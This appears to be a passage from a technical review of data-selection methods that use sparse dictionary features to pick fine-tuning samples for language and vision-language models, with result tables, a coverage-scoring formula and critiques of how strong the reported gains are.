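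Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, fixed the length at 256 tokens so that no method could win by choosing long samples. They ranked features by how strong, frequent and steady they were across a dataset, then picked the 100 samples that expressed the top features most strongly. They compared this with GRAPE, which prefers samples close to what the model would already write, and S2L, which uses the training losses of a smaller model:

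| Selection of 100 samples | Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat | Qwen3 8B on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 18.55 |
| GRAPE | 0.55 | 22.61 |
| S2L | 1.07 | 21.73 |
| Features | 1.83 | 20.51 |

The scores combine a win rate against a reference model with a benchmark average. The feature method was the best of the three on Llama and the worst on Qwen, though it beat random selection on both. The Llama result is fragile because a win rate of 0.95% on 300 questions is only about three wins.

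Two controls would help settle the question for VLMs. One is to shuffle the weights among the features and rank the data again. This keeps the effect of the number of active features but removes any information about images and text. If the shuffled ranking gives equally good models, the weights contribute nothing. The other is to compare only samples with similar numbers of text and image tokens.

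### Later selection of image-text data

*Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that dictionary features can help select data for VLMs. The researchers use a separate embedding model, rather than the VLM they fine-tune, to turn each sample into one vector. They then train a TopK dictionary of 131,072 features on those vectors, with 64 active at a time.

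They first divide the dataset into 256 groups of samples with similar inputs. Within each group, they select samples one at a time, always taking the sample $i$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega_i|}\sum_{j\in\Omega_i}\frac{k_{ij}}{M_j}\cdot\frac{1}{n_j+1}\;+\;\eta_i$$

Here $\Omega_i$ is the set of features active on the sample, $k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $M_j$ is that feature's highest activation in the dataset. $n_j$ is the number of samples already selected from the group that activate feature $j$. A small VLM rates the sample's quality $\eta_i$ as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

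Suppose a sample has two active features, each at half of its maximum. If the group's selection doesn't contain the first feature yet and contains the second three times, the first term is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ¼) / 2 = 0.31. Because the term is divided by the number of active features, a sample doesn't score higher just for having more of them, unlike in Lou and colleagues' sum. The term also shrinks as the selection gains more samples with the same features.

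The group fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10% of Vision-Flan, a dataset of 187 visual tasks, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The scores are percentages of full-data performance, averaged over the benchmarks:

| How they selected the 10% | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.3 |
| Groups, with random samples from each | 97.7 |
| Groups and feature coverage | 100.0 |
| Groups, feature coverage and quality ratings | 102.1 |

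Feature coverage adds 2.3 points to random selection from the same groups, and this comparison isolates its effect better than any by Lou and colleagues. Grouping and quality ratings each add about as much. No experiment tests quality ratings without the dictionary, and the ratings may dominate the full method. Once the selection contains each of a sample's features at least four times, the coverage term can't exceed 0.2, which is less than one step on the rating scale, so coverage can then only decide between samples with the same rating.

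The percentages can also overstate how well the method works. With 5% of Vision-Flan, the full method averaged 99.5% of the full-data result, but it did worse than full-data training on 8 of 13 benchmark scores and reached only 75% of the full-data result on AI2D, a test about science diagrams. It scored much higher than full-data training on two document-reading tests, DocVQA and InfoVQA, and without these the average would be 94%. Full-data training scored below 16 on both, and even a random 5% of the data did better. At the same size, SemDeDup, which removes near-duplicate samples without a dictionary, averaged 99.45%.

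The method's advantage over random selection varied on other models. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it was 4.4, 0.8 and 3.0 points with 5%, 10% and 15% of the data, but the method never exceeded 94% of full-data performance. On Qwen2-VL-2B, with a dataset of reasoning examples, the advantage was 0.6 to 2.2 points.

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, choose a new subset of the data in every epoch, mostly to train image classifiers. They use a dictionary, trained on CLIP embeddings by default, to favour samples with common features at first and samples with rare features later. Each time they use a sample, its score falls, so the same few samples don't dominate. Lou and colleagues rank the data only once, before fine-tuning starts, so a sample keeps its rank in all three epochs, even after the model has learned from it.
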